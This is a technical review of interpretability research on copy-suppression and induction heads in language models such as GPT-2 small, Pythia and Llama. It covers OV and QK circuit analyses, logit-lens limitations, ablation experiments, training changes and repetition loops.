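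Over the whole dataset, L24H5 has an average margin of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.78. Margins of 0.81 on half the prompts and −0.75 on the other half would give exactly these values, though the real split is less clean because margins also vary within categories. A search that ranks heads by their average margin would miss L24H5, as well as L18H10, whose average is 0.00.

These results count against the idea that the heads promote or reduce copying equally strongly whatever the topic. They are weaker evidence about whether a head recalls or suppresses. In CounterFact, the true and false answers usually belong to the same category, as "Apple" and "Google" do, so switching from companies to languages changes both the answer a head might recall and the answer it might suppress. Campregher and colleagues suggest using prompts in which the two answers come from different domains. Prompts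 about companies also often have the true answer in the subject, so the categories differ in more than topic.

L24H5 adds more to the true answer in some prompts and more to the false one in others, possibly because it always raises the scores of the same place names. It could do this without using memory or context to select an answer, so the variation doesn't show that the head has mixed roles.

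### What the OV circuits write about

Campregher and colleagues then checked whether the heads' weights matched these categories. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simpler ones. For a head's OV circuit:

VO = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term has an input direction uₖ, an output direction vₖ and a singular value σₖ, which is never negative and sets the term's strength. When the head attends to a position with residual vector x, the term writes

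σₖ (x · uₖ) vₖᵀ

The dot product measures how far x points along the input direction, and the head writes the output direction scaled by that amount and by σₖ. The OV matrix of a Pythia-6.9B head has 4,096 rows and columns, but at most 128 of its singular values are above zero. Multiplying an output direction by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. Campregher and colleagues listed the highest-scoring tokens for the strongest directions and looked for common themes.

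| Head in Pythia-6.9B | Answer it favours | Where it has most effect | Themes in its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L15H17 | False | Across the dataset | Mostly grammar, no clear topic |
| L16H17 | False | Organizations | Hard to interpret, no geography |
| L19H31 | False | Locations and languages | Some US geography, some materials |
| L20H18 | True | Locations and languages | Locations and languages |
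| L21H7 | True | Organizations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| L24H5 | False for locations, true for languages | Locations and languages | Mostly English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

The match is good for L20H18, reasonable for L24H5 and weak for L19H31. L21H7's themes have no obvious connection to organizations. L15H17, the head that most favours the false answer, has no clear topic, which makes sense for a head that copies whatever the prompt contains. Yu and colleagues found the same for their strongest in-context head in 2023.

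These lists don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the tokens in them. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves the term unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but it turns the highest-scoring tokens into the lowest-scoring ones. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) calls singular vectors "intrinsically unoriented" for this reason and interprets both directions of each one. Even with the signs fixed, x · uₖ can be positive for one input and negative for another. L20H18's list could therefore come from a head that promotes place names or from one that suppresses them.

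The individual directions can also be unstable. If two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix their directions, which changes the token lists.

Later work has given the method a firmer basis. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) notes that researchers had been reading features from singular vectors without a sound justification. It shows that singular vectors align with features in a model whose features are directly observable, and derives conditions under which one should expect this. In experiments on pronouns, *Beyond Components* (2025) replaced the activity along gender-related singular directions with the average for the opposite gender, amplified the directions, and measured the effect on the choice between "he" and "she". It also found that a single head can perform several overlapping functions along different directions.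 A similar experiment on L24H5 could test whether separate directions account for its behaviour on locations and languages, which token lists alone can't establish.

### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens relies on intermediate vectors already being in the format that the output layer uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, but early in a network they often aren't. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's failure in early layers as well established and finds that its top predictions there are mostly uncommon tokens. The near-zero margins in layers 0 to 4 of GPT-2 small therefore don't prove that those layers play no part. The problem is less serious for L10H7 and L11H10, which are in the last two layers. It may be worse in newer models, since Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no effect in the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and suspected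 that the lens was partly the cause.

The lens also counts only direct effects, which can make it very misleading. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a four-layer model, where six heads in layer 2 together erase about 91% of what L0H2, a head in the first layer, writes.

One of their prompts ends "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". According to the lens, L0H2 helped raise "bottom" above "top". But when the researchers gave L0H2 inputs from unrelated texts, its measured contribution stayed about the same, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The researchers recommend measuring heads on varied prompts and replacing their activations to check the results.

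Few later components could erase what L10H7 and L11H10 write, and only the final MLP comes after L11H10. But these two heads may well be erasing what earlier components wrote. If L10H7 cancels part of what L9H6 wrote, the lens still measures L9H6's full contribution and attributes the cancellation to L10H7. The copying heads' positive margins would then overstate their net contribution to "Google".

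A large contribution also doesn't have to be useful. In the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it. This is less of a worry on conflict prompts, where "Google" is a leading candidate and lowering its score by a point changes the probabilities. Even so, researchers now tend to use these measurements to choose heads for further tests. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses them to find heads that a single wrong example can sway, then ablates those heads because attribution "does not guarantee causal influence".

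Better readings of the same prompts still couldn't show whether L10H7 responds to falsity, because every one of them states a falsehood.

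## One head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary text

Most repetition in ordinary writing has nothing to do with true or false statements, so researchers can use web pages to study what L10H7 does when nobody has planted a falsehood. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied the head's behaviour on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They concluded that copy suppression is the head's main role across the whole dataset.

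### What happens at "All's fair in love and"

At "and", the last word of the phrase, L10H7 forms its query from the vector that earlier layers have written there, which the logit lens decodes as a prediction of "love". The query best matches the key at the earlier "love". The OV circuit maps the vector at that position to one that points away from the unembedding direction for "love". Without L10H7, the model continues the phrase with "love".

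This head differs from an induction head in its query. At "and", an induction head would attend to whatever followed an earlier "and", while L10H7 attends to any earlier copy of the word the model is about to produce, regardless of what came before that copy.

To find out how typical the example is, the researchers applied mean ablation to the head and ranked positions in OpenWebText by how much the loss rose. The top 5% of positions accounted for half of all the loss that the head saves. From these they drew a sample and checked each case against three conditions, one for each step of the algorithm:

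- Just before L10H7, a token from the context was among the ten most likely next tokens.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords". In a passage about Beijing, the model favours "Beijing" after "A university in", but the next word is "Northeastern". The head helps in both cases, and neither involves a false statement.

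The sample covers only the cases in which the head helped most. Over all positions, L10H7 raised the loss almost as often as it lowered it. A head that suppresses copies whether or not they are right would produce this near-even split, because it raises the loss whenever the repeated word does come next. The split is weak evidence on its own, though, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

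L10H7 affects the output mostly directly rather than through later components. Removing its direct contribution raised the average loss (about 3.03) by 0.010, while removing only its effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. A test of the head's weights that covers only the direct route can therefore capture most of its role.

### What the head writes

Running text covers only the words that happen to occur in it, while the weights cover the whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues built the table of attended tokens against predicted tokens that Elhage and colleagues had used to look for copying, with one change. In place of the embedding matrix they used the output of the first MLP for each token, Ê, which they call the effective embedding. Later layers of GPT-2 small seem to read a token's identity mainly from there. When the researchers subtracted the original embedding from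 the stream straight after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The table is

T = Ê · V · O · U

The row for "love" shows how each logit changes, up to a scale factor, when the head attends to "love" and nothing else. The diagonal entry in that row is the change in the logit for "love" itself. The diagonal entry is among the ten lowest of the 50,257 in its row for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. If the entries were in random order, it would be among the ten lowest for about 0.02% of tokens.

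In real text, the vector at a position also contains information about its context. The researchers therefore collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText between which L10H7's attention was above 10%, and measured how the head's output from the attended token changed the logits. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

Many of the exceptions in the weights are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". In 42% of the real-text pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but was not the lowest. In nine out of ten of those pairs, the head lowered a variant of the attended token the most, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". The vectors for such variants are similar, but not enough to explain all of the overlap. The researchers suggest that the head suppresses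 a word together with its close relatives.

These results are hard to reconcile with copy regulation. When the head attends to a token, its OV circuit lowers that token's score in nearly every case, so the head could raise the score of a true copy only if the context reversed the sign. In the check on real text, the sign usually did not reverse, although the check didn't examine true statements separately.

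This test doesn't rule out selective counterfactual suppression, because a selective head could have exactly the same OV circuit. Whether L10H7 is selective depends on its QK circuit.

### What draws its attention

For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues made a second table. Its queries are predictions, so each one starts from a token's unembedding vector, and its keys start from effective embeddings:

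S = Uᵀ · Q · Kᵀ · Êᵀ

The row for "love" shows how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary if the model were predicting "love". In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, which means the head would attend more to the predicted token than to any other token in the vocabulary.

A simpler head that just attends from each word to earlier copies of the same word might also have large diagonal entries. This is because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the vector that represents "love" as a prediction also represents it as an input. To control for this, the researchers replaced the predictions on the query side with effective embeddings, which stand for the word at the current position. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower. In a close variant of the comparison, the median token ranked first when the model was predicting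 it and about 78th when it was the current word. L3H0, a head that does match duplicate words, showed the reverse pattern, with a median rank of 2 for the current word and about 1,900 for the predicted one.

The head's attention also responds to particular copying heads. The evidence comes from the indirect object task, where a typical sentence mentions John and Mary and stops just before naming the person Mary gave something to. The model should continue with "John". In GPT-2 small, L9H6 and L9H9 copy "John" to the output, and they are also two of the heads that most favour "Google" on conflict prompts.

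The researchers multiplied the OV circuit of each copying head by the QK circuits of later heads to calculate which name a later head would attend to after the earlier head copied a given name. Across 141 names, the copied name had a median rank of 1 for both L10H7 and L11H10.

Next they replaced the input that L10H7 and L11H10 receive from the copying heads with activations from other prompts. L10H7 then attended to "John" only 0.08 more than to the first "Mary", and L11H10 only 0.0006 more. The copying heads' output therefore controls where the suppressing heads attend, at least in this task.

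No step in this mechanism requires a comparison with stored facts. But the table S uses an idealised query that contains only one prediction. To test that simplification, the researchers recalculated L10H7's attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction. This reproduced just 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%.

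Something else in the residual stream must therefore influence the head's attention, but McDougall and colleagues have one reason to think it is not a separate function. On the text where the head was most useful, the unexplained part of the query tended to matter in the same places as the predicted token's direction.

A truth-sensitive signal could still enter here. L10H7 lowers whatever it attends to, so if it treats true and false copies differently, it most likely does so by attending to them differently. The improved calculation failed badly in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word, the kind that conflict prompts use, such as "Google" and "Apple".

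### Removing everything except copy suppression

The two tables describe the head's circuits separately and under simplified conditions. To measure how much of the head's behaviour on real text they explain together, McDougall and colleagues invented *copy-suppression-preserving ablation* (CSPA), which removes everything except copy suppression from the head's output.

A head's output is a sum of contributions from earlier positions. CSPA first keeps the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces the rest with averages. It then reduces each kept contribution to its component along the attended token's own unembedding direction, and discards that component unless it is negative. After "All's fair in love and", the reduced head can still attend to "love" and lower the prediction of "love", but it can't directly raise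 the prediction of "war".

The researchers then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If π is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and π′ the altered one, then

D(π ‖ π′) = Σₜ π(t) · ln( π(t) / π′(t) )

They averaged this over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for mean ablation (MA) of the head's whole direct effect, and defined

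effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A score of 100% would mean that copy suppression accounts for the head's entire effect on the output, and 0% would mean that keeping only copy suppression is no better than removing the head entirely. L10H7 scored 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head reads gave a score of 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head entirely changed the predictions most, the CSPA score was 88.1%.

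The 95.2% result means that nearly all of the head's effect comes through tokens the model already predicts strongly. Anything else that influences the head's attention therefore acts mostly within that small group, where it might still determine which tokens the head suppresses and by how much.

The 76.9% score is a share of KL divergence, not the share of occasions on which the head suppresses a copy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If CSPA kept 52% of every change that L10H7 makes and lost the other 48%, the remaining divergence would be about 0.48², or 23%, of the divergence from full removal, and the formula would give 77%. A score of 76.9% is therefore compatible with losing nearly half of the head's effect on each logit.

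Other measures give different results. CSPA recovered 82% of the average change in loss, where helpful and harmful effects partly cancel, but only 45% of the absolute change. The latter figure rose to 73.3% in the 1% of cases with the largest changes. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens with very low probabilities, whereas the loss can change a lot when such a token is the correct one.

The figure is also less impressive when compared with other heads' scores. L10H7 scored highest in layers 9 to 11, but many other heads scored above 50%, including heads that don't specialise in suppression, so the useful baseline is well above zero. The case that copy suppression is L10H7's main role is still strong, because the weight tests and the sample of ordinary text support it independently of this measure.

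In 2024, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* found the same behaviour using a different method, sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of the features in GPT-2 small's attention layers make the model less likely to predict a token that appeared earlier in the text.

### Random tokens and correct names

Olsson and colleagues found anti-induction heads in 2022. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy-suppressing heads reacting to the predictions of induction heads.

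McDougall and colleagues gave each head in a range of GPT-2, Pythia and other models two scores. The anti-induction score measures how much the head directly lowers the logit of the correct next token in a repeated string of random tokens. The copy-suppression score measures how much it lowers the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task. Among heads with two positive scores, the scores correlated strongly, and this pattern extended to models of about 6 billion parameters. L10H7 had the highest value on both scores, as they note in the first version of their paper.

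Neither task contains a falsehood, so this is the strongest evidence in the study that L10H7 doesn't respond only to falsehoods. On the indirect object task, though, the head doesn't lower "John" enough to change the model's answer.

The correlation leaves out heads that suppress in one task and promote in the other, and it can't show that two heads with similar scores work in the same way. The weight tests identify the mechanism for L10H7, but the correlation is the only evidence for most of the other heads.

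Neither task involves a fact that the model has memorised, so L10H7 might still suppress true copies less than other copies. In 2025, Campregher and colleagues tested prompts containing true statements and concluded that copy suppression is general.

A single task can easily give a misleading picture of what a head does. On the indirect object task, researchers called heads like L10H7 "negative name movers" because these heads lowered the score of the correct name. They called such heads "anti-induction heads" on repeated strings, and called L10H7 a "factual recall head" on conflict prompts. One rule, lowering the score of a token that is both predicted and already present in the text, explains the head's behaviour in the first two settings and predicts its effect on "Google" in the third.

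### Why training might produce it

McDougall and colleagues offered three explanations, all of which they called speculative, for why one head would lower predictions that other heads have just raised.

One possible reason the head formed is that suppression reduces overconfidence. Suppose earlier heads raise the probability of a repeated word from 0.90 to 0.99. If the word is right, the loss falls by about 0.1. If it is wrong, and the text continues with the only other candidate, the loss rises by 2.3. The increase in confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the word is right more than 96% of the time. L10H7 reduces a measure of the model's overconfidence. It also makes the model's predictions less concentrated, whereas most heads make them more concentrated. The reduced overconfidence might still be a side effect.

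A third possibility is that the model first learns to copy crudely, and then learns suppression to correct mistakes such as "love and love". This would explain why the head tends not to suppress function words. An earlier "of" is weak evidence that "of" will come next, so there would be less crude copying of such words to correct. The other two explanations are also consistent with the head's treatment of function words, partly because these words have smaller unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small.

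The last explanation applies only to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In these models, the embedding of the current word passes directly to the output and raises that word's score, so a head might form to cancel this. This can't fully explain suppression heads, because they also appear in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

In October 2026, *Copying Before Suppression* used the indirect object task to provide evidence on the order in which copying and suppression develop. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name in only 32% of prompts, because some heads were copying the repeated name. At that point L8H9, the head that later did most to suppress the repeated name, gave it less than 1% of its attention. By step 3,000, L8H9 gave the repeated name 85% of its attention.

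The researchers then put this head's fully trained weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the correct name. Equivalent transplants closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed the same order of development.

That order fits with suppression correcting copying, but doesn't establish it. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may teach copying first. The Pythia heads also lower the wrong name's score, whereas L10H7 lowers the right name's score in the same task, so they may not be the same kind of head.

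Suppression can also develop in a head that doesn't receive the copying head's output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found this in small models that sort lists, where the two heads work in parallel. The suppressing head therefore can't be responding to the copying head's errors. It makes small adjustments to what the copying head writes, and the loss is slightly lower than it would be if the suppressing head did nothing. This is closer to the first explanation, in which suppression adjusts the model's confidence.

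Heads may share this role with MLPs. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines "entropy neurons", which change how concentrated the model's predictions are while barely changing the tokens' ranking. Earlier work had found that induction heads affect these neurons, which suggests that the neurons might help regulate copying. Such a neuron could make a model less certain of "Google", but it would rarely rank "Apple" above it.

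### Suppression in larger and newer models

L10H7 is an unusually clear case. When McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in the indirect object task. The effects were weaker in the Pythia models and weaker still in Llama-2 7B and 13B, where some heads suppressed copies in ordinary text but not in repeated random strings. On the indirect object task, the Llama heads didn't split into one group that promoted the correct name and another that suppressed it.

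McDougall and colleagues also repeatedly found Llama heads whose OV circuits had mostly negative eigenvalues, a sign of suppression. But no other head they found was as clean as L10H7 when they restricted each head's output to the unembedding directions. Suppression heads in larger models probably write more than the negative of a single token.

Researchers can now search for such heads more systematically. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) generalized the weight-based approach into a framework, MAPS, which scores, without running the model, how strongly each head implements a chosen operation. A framework like this could list candidate suppression heads in a new model, though they would still need testing on text.

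Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that promotion and suppression overlap in newer models. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, where a model has to recall a new answer and avoid repeating earlier ones. Most heads contributed moderately to both tasks, promoting some tokens and suppressing others. This fits the mixed-roles hypothesis better than a division into recall heads and suppression heads.

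In their 2026 work on negated questions, Yoon and colleagues also found that a group of heads was involved. In Gemma 3 12B, they replaced the outputs of five heads with those the same heads produce when the question is not negated. This shifted a normalised measure of the gap between the original answer and its alternative by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4-billion-parameter version, five separately chosen heads shifted the measure by 29.5%, but random heads shifted it by 12.0%, so the chosen heads stood out less.

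The broadest study of heads in a recent commercial model is *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They presented a tool for viewing what a head does across a large sample of text and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that a head's behaviour on broad text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

Earlier work had identified one of their example heads as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad range of text, it also links the two tokens of years such as 1776 ("1" and "776") and joins the pieces of long words, so it has several unrelated functions. Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The researchers now think it copies whatever earlier content is about to become relevant. This head, like L10H7, seems to have a single function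 that is broader than its original description.

A third head is relevant to whether selective suppression is possible. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country when only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. This happens because the head's QK circuit gives a country's query and the keys of its own cities a negative cosine similarity, averaging −0.47, while the average for cities elsewhere is about zero. Before the head's weights are applied, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17.

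The researchers call this "same-set suppression", meaning that the head attends less to cities that belong. The experiment doesn't show whether the head also lowers the foreign city's logit, as a selective suppressor would. It does show that a QK circuit can respond to a mismatch with the model's knowledge of the world. Selective counterfactual suppression requires this ability, and nobody has found it in L10H7. Even in this head, the pattern was much less clear in ordinary text than in the test sentences. Some examples had no connection with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region.

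HeadVis makes it easier to run similar checks on heads in other models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version in June 2026 that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Anyone who uses conflict prompts to find a head in one of these models can look up how it behaves on a broad range of text.

Single heads may be the wrong unit for such a search. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of its learned features could draw on the attention patterns of several heads. When the researchers limited every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In a related experiment, two layers were easier to describe together than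 separately. If several heads in a large model jointly perform copy suppression, none of them will look like L10H7, and removing any one may change little.

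## Removing heads

Measured with the logit lens, L10H7 and L11H10 each lower the score of "Google" by about one point on conflict prompts. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues removed both heads at once to test whether the model's answer depends on them. The share of prompts on which GPT-2 small favoured the true answer fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

On 10,000 prompts, those percentages are about 413 true answers before removing the heads and about 65 after. Removing them therefore eliminated 84% of the true answers but changed the outcome in only about 3.5% of all prompts. In most of the prompts where the model had answered "Apple", its lead over "Google" was probably small. The two heads together lower the score of "Google" by about 2.2 points on average. If removing them simply restored those points, "Google" would overtake "Apple" wherever "Apple" had led by less than that. In the other 96% of prompts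 "Google" was already ahead, so a count of answers can't show any effect there.

All five hypotheses predict the drop, although the mixed roles hypothesis does so only if the heads contribute more from memory than from context. The experiment shows that the model's true answers depend on the two heads, which the logit lens alone could not show. It doesn't show whether the heads respond to falsity.

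Experiments with repeated text don't require false statements. Most of those that remove heads target the heads that copy rather than the heads that oppose copying, but the two groups interact.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models without MLPs, and the models lost most of their in-context learning, which is any improvement a model gets from earlier text in the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites head removal as causal evidence for the small models, but adds that the mechanism behind induction is more complex in larger ones.

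One complication is that a model can copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name. Its example is "waxwing", which a model may read as the three tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head raises the score of whichever piece comes next, while a concept induction head carries the whole word and so should also help with the later pieces.

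To find concept heads, the researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, then repeated the random tokens up to the point where the word would come next. In a second version, they replaced the first half with unrelated tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the end of the first version and put it into the second at the same position. If this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second token, the head's output probably carried information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next one. The two searches found mostly different heads.

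The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with average outputs. They gave the model lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense tokens without its token heads, but it could still translate and supply synonyms and antonyms. Without its concept heads, it got worse at those three tasks but could still copy nonsense tokens. It could copy English words with either group removed, presumably because each group is enough on its own.

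With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that the unaltered model copied exactly. The altered model wrote "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, the larger of the two main models in the work on conflict prompts.

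"Google" is both a single token and a name with a meaning, so either kind of head could copy it to the end of a conflict prompt. If a researcher removed the token heads and the model still answered "Google", the token heads could still have contributed to the original answer. The two routes are also harder to tell apart for single-token words. When Feucht and colleagues restricted the lists to these words, they found the same pattern, but it was weaker.

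### Training a model not to copy

Removing heads from a finished model can test what that model relies on, but not what it would have learned if the heads had never formed. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) addressed the second question in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the training.

Researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the tokens. For example, if "public static" has already appeared in a text, the "static" in a later "public static" is excluded. They call the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once.

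By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random strings was 66% below the ordinary model's. The smaller number of counted tokens doesn't explain this gap. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5% after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

The HAPAX model could still learn from examples when the answer was not in the prompt. In one such task, the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model has to pair Egypt with Cairo. Across 34 tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers excluded examples with the same answer as the question, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model had apparently gotten some of its earlier score by copying answers from the examples.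 The accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though two supplementary runs showed similar trends.

In their 2022 work on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than early on. Şahin and colleagues found that this measure worsened during HAPAX training, even as the model learned to do tasks from examples. When they calculated it only for tokens that copying can't predict, the measure no longer jumped suddenly in the ordinary model. The jump that coincides with the formation of induction heads therefore mostly reflects better copying.

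HAPAX training also produced more heads that work against copying. The researchers took the ten heads in each model that attended most to the correct next token in repeated random strings. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten lowered that token's score, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Suppression would lower the loss under the HAPAX training rule. Suppose "static" has followed "public" before, and "public" appears again. If "static" follows, the token doesn't count towards the loss, but if any other word follows, it does. The earlier continuation is therefore wrong whenever the token counts, so a head that lowers its score always helps. HAPAX penalises every attempt to copy on these tokens, as well as no longer rewarding copying.

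Suppression therefore became more common under a rule that doesn't depend on truth. This supports the idea that a model can readily learn general copy suppression, and the two suppressing heads in the ordinary model suggest that normal training produces it too. However, tests on random strings can't show whether such heads would also suppress true statements.

### Loops in generated text

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase. Induction heads are an obvious possible cause, since each repetition gives them another match. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attributed the problem to these heads dominating the output once repetition begins, in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, but Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025.

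Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ran a more direct test in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They took 100 generated texts that contained loops and removed heads at the point where the repetition began by setting their attention weights to zero. Removing the top 3% of induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B (31 of its 1,024 heads) sharply reduced repetition. Removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of it back.

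Doan and colleagues conclude that only a small group of heads is responsible for the loops, but the rebound has at least two other possible explanations. Removing more heads may have removed some that were suppressing repetition. Doan and colleagues ranked the heads by where they attend on repeated random tokens, without checking what the heads write. A suppressing head can attend to the same token as an induction head, as two of the top ten heads did in the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues. Removing more heads may also have damaged the model badly enough to cause loops.

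Removing the 31 heads also made the model worse at identifying patterned sequences. In another experiment, the model was given ten labelled sequences and had to label a new one "Foo" if it followed a pattern, such as XHXH, and "Bar" if it didn't. The share of patterned sequences that it labelled correctly fell by 75 to 77 percentage points on three tasks with letters, and by 53 and 63 points on two tasks with words.

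Those figures overstate the loss of ability, because the model's accuracy on sequences without a pattern rose by 3 to 38 points. Half of the sequences had a pattern, so overall accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points. Part of the larger drop on sequences with a pattern seems to come from the model answering "Bar" more often.

Some MLP neurons also become more active once a loop starts. Removing 250 of these "repetition neurons" from the last layers cut loops by up to 40%, but lowered performance on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 points. Removing the same number from the middle layers reduced loops with little effect on the labelling tasks. When Doan and colleagues removed the induction heads and the late neurons together, performance on patterned sequences fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They suggest that the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons. An earlier study,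 *Repetition Neurons* (2024), only partly supports this idea. It found that the neurons and the induction heads peaked in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but it found no strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA.

Loops may also have more than one cause. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two kinds of prompt that lead Pythia-1.4B into the same loop. The first is the opening of an ordinary sentence, which sent the model into a loop in 82% of 16,000 cases. The second contains the looping phrase twice. They measured whether each head favoured the next token of the loop or the most likely alternative.

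With the second kind of prompt, a few heads pushed against the loop, and they grew stronger and more numerous with each cycle, as the model became more confident in the loop. General copy suppression, in which a head lowers any token that is both predicted and already present, predicts this pattern. But it also predicts that heads would push against the loop after ordinary sentences, where the model was confident from the start, and no head did so significantly.

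Mahaut and Franzon's method may have hidden some heads that lower the probability of the model's final output. They trained a mapping to translate the heads' outputs into predictions that match that final output. If a head makes the final token less likely, its output still carries information about that token, so a trained mapping could make the head appear to raise the token's probability. Removing the heads and counting the loops would be a better test.

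Researchers also disagree about whether loops come from repetition in the training text or from the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) treats the question as open, partly because causal experiments require training new models and so cover only a few. The paper also cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form at all, so the two explanations overlap.

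### Self-repair

The effect of removing a head also depends on how later components respond. The first known example of self-repair came from the indirect object task, in which the model has to name John as the person Mary gave something to. Researchers score the model by the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary".

In GPT-2 small, three heads, including L9H6 and L9H9, do most of the work of copying "John", while L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads and measured how much every later component contributed to the score before and after. If component c contributed x_c before the removal and y_c afterwards, then

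share of repair = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all components after the copying heads. Here is a calculation with invented numbers:

| Components | Before removal | After removal | Change | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | +5.0 | 0 | | |
| Suppression heads | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 40% |
| Backup heads | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 50% |
| Other later components | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 10% |
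| Total score | +4.0 | +2.0 | | |

The copying heads contribute 5 points directly, but removing them lowers the score by only 2 because later components make up the other 3. The effect of removing the heads therefore underestimates their direct contribution by more than half.

In the real model, L10H7 and L11H10 account for 39% of the repair. This figure doesn't measure how much of the original score the model recovers. In the invented example, the suppression heads still suppress "John" after the removal, but by less, because there is less copying to suppress.

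While the copying heads are predicting "John", backup heads attend less to that name. When the copying heads are removed, backup heads attend to it more and raise its score. Suppression heads lower the score of a name they attend to. They attend less to "John" when the copying stops, so they lower its score less. Both responses raise the score for the task.

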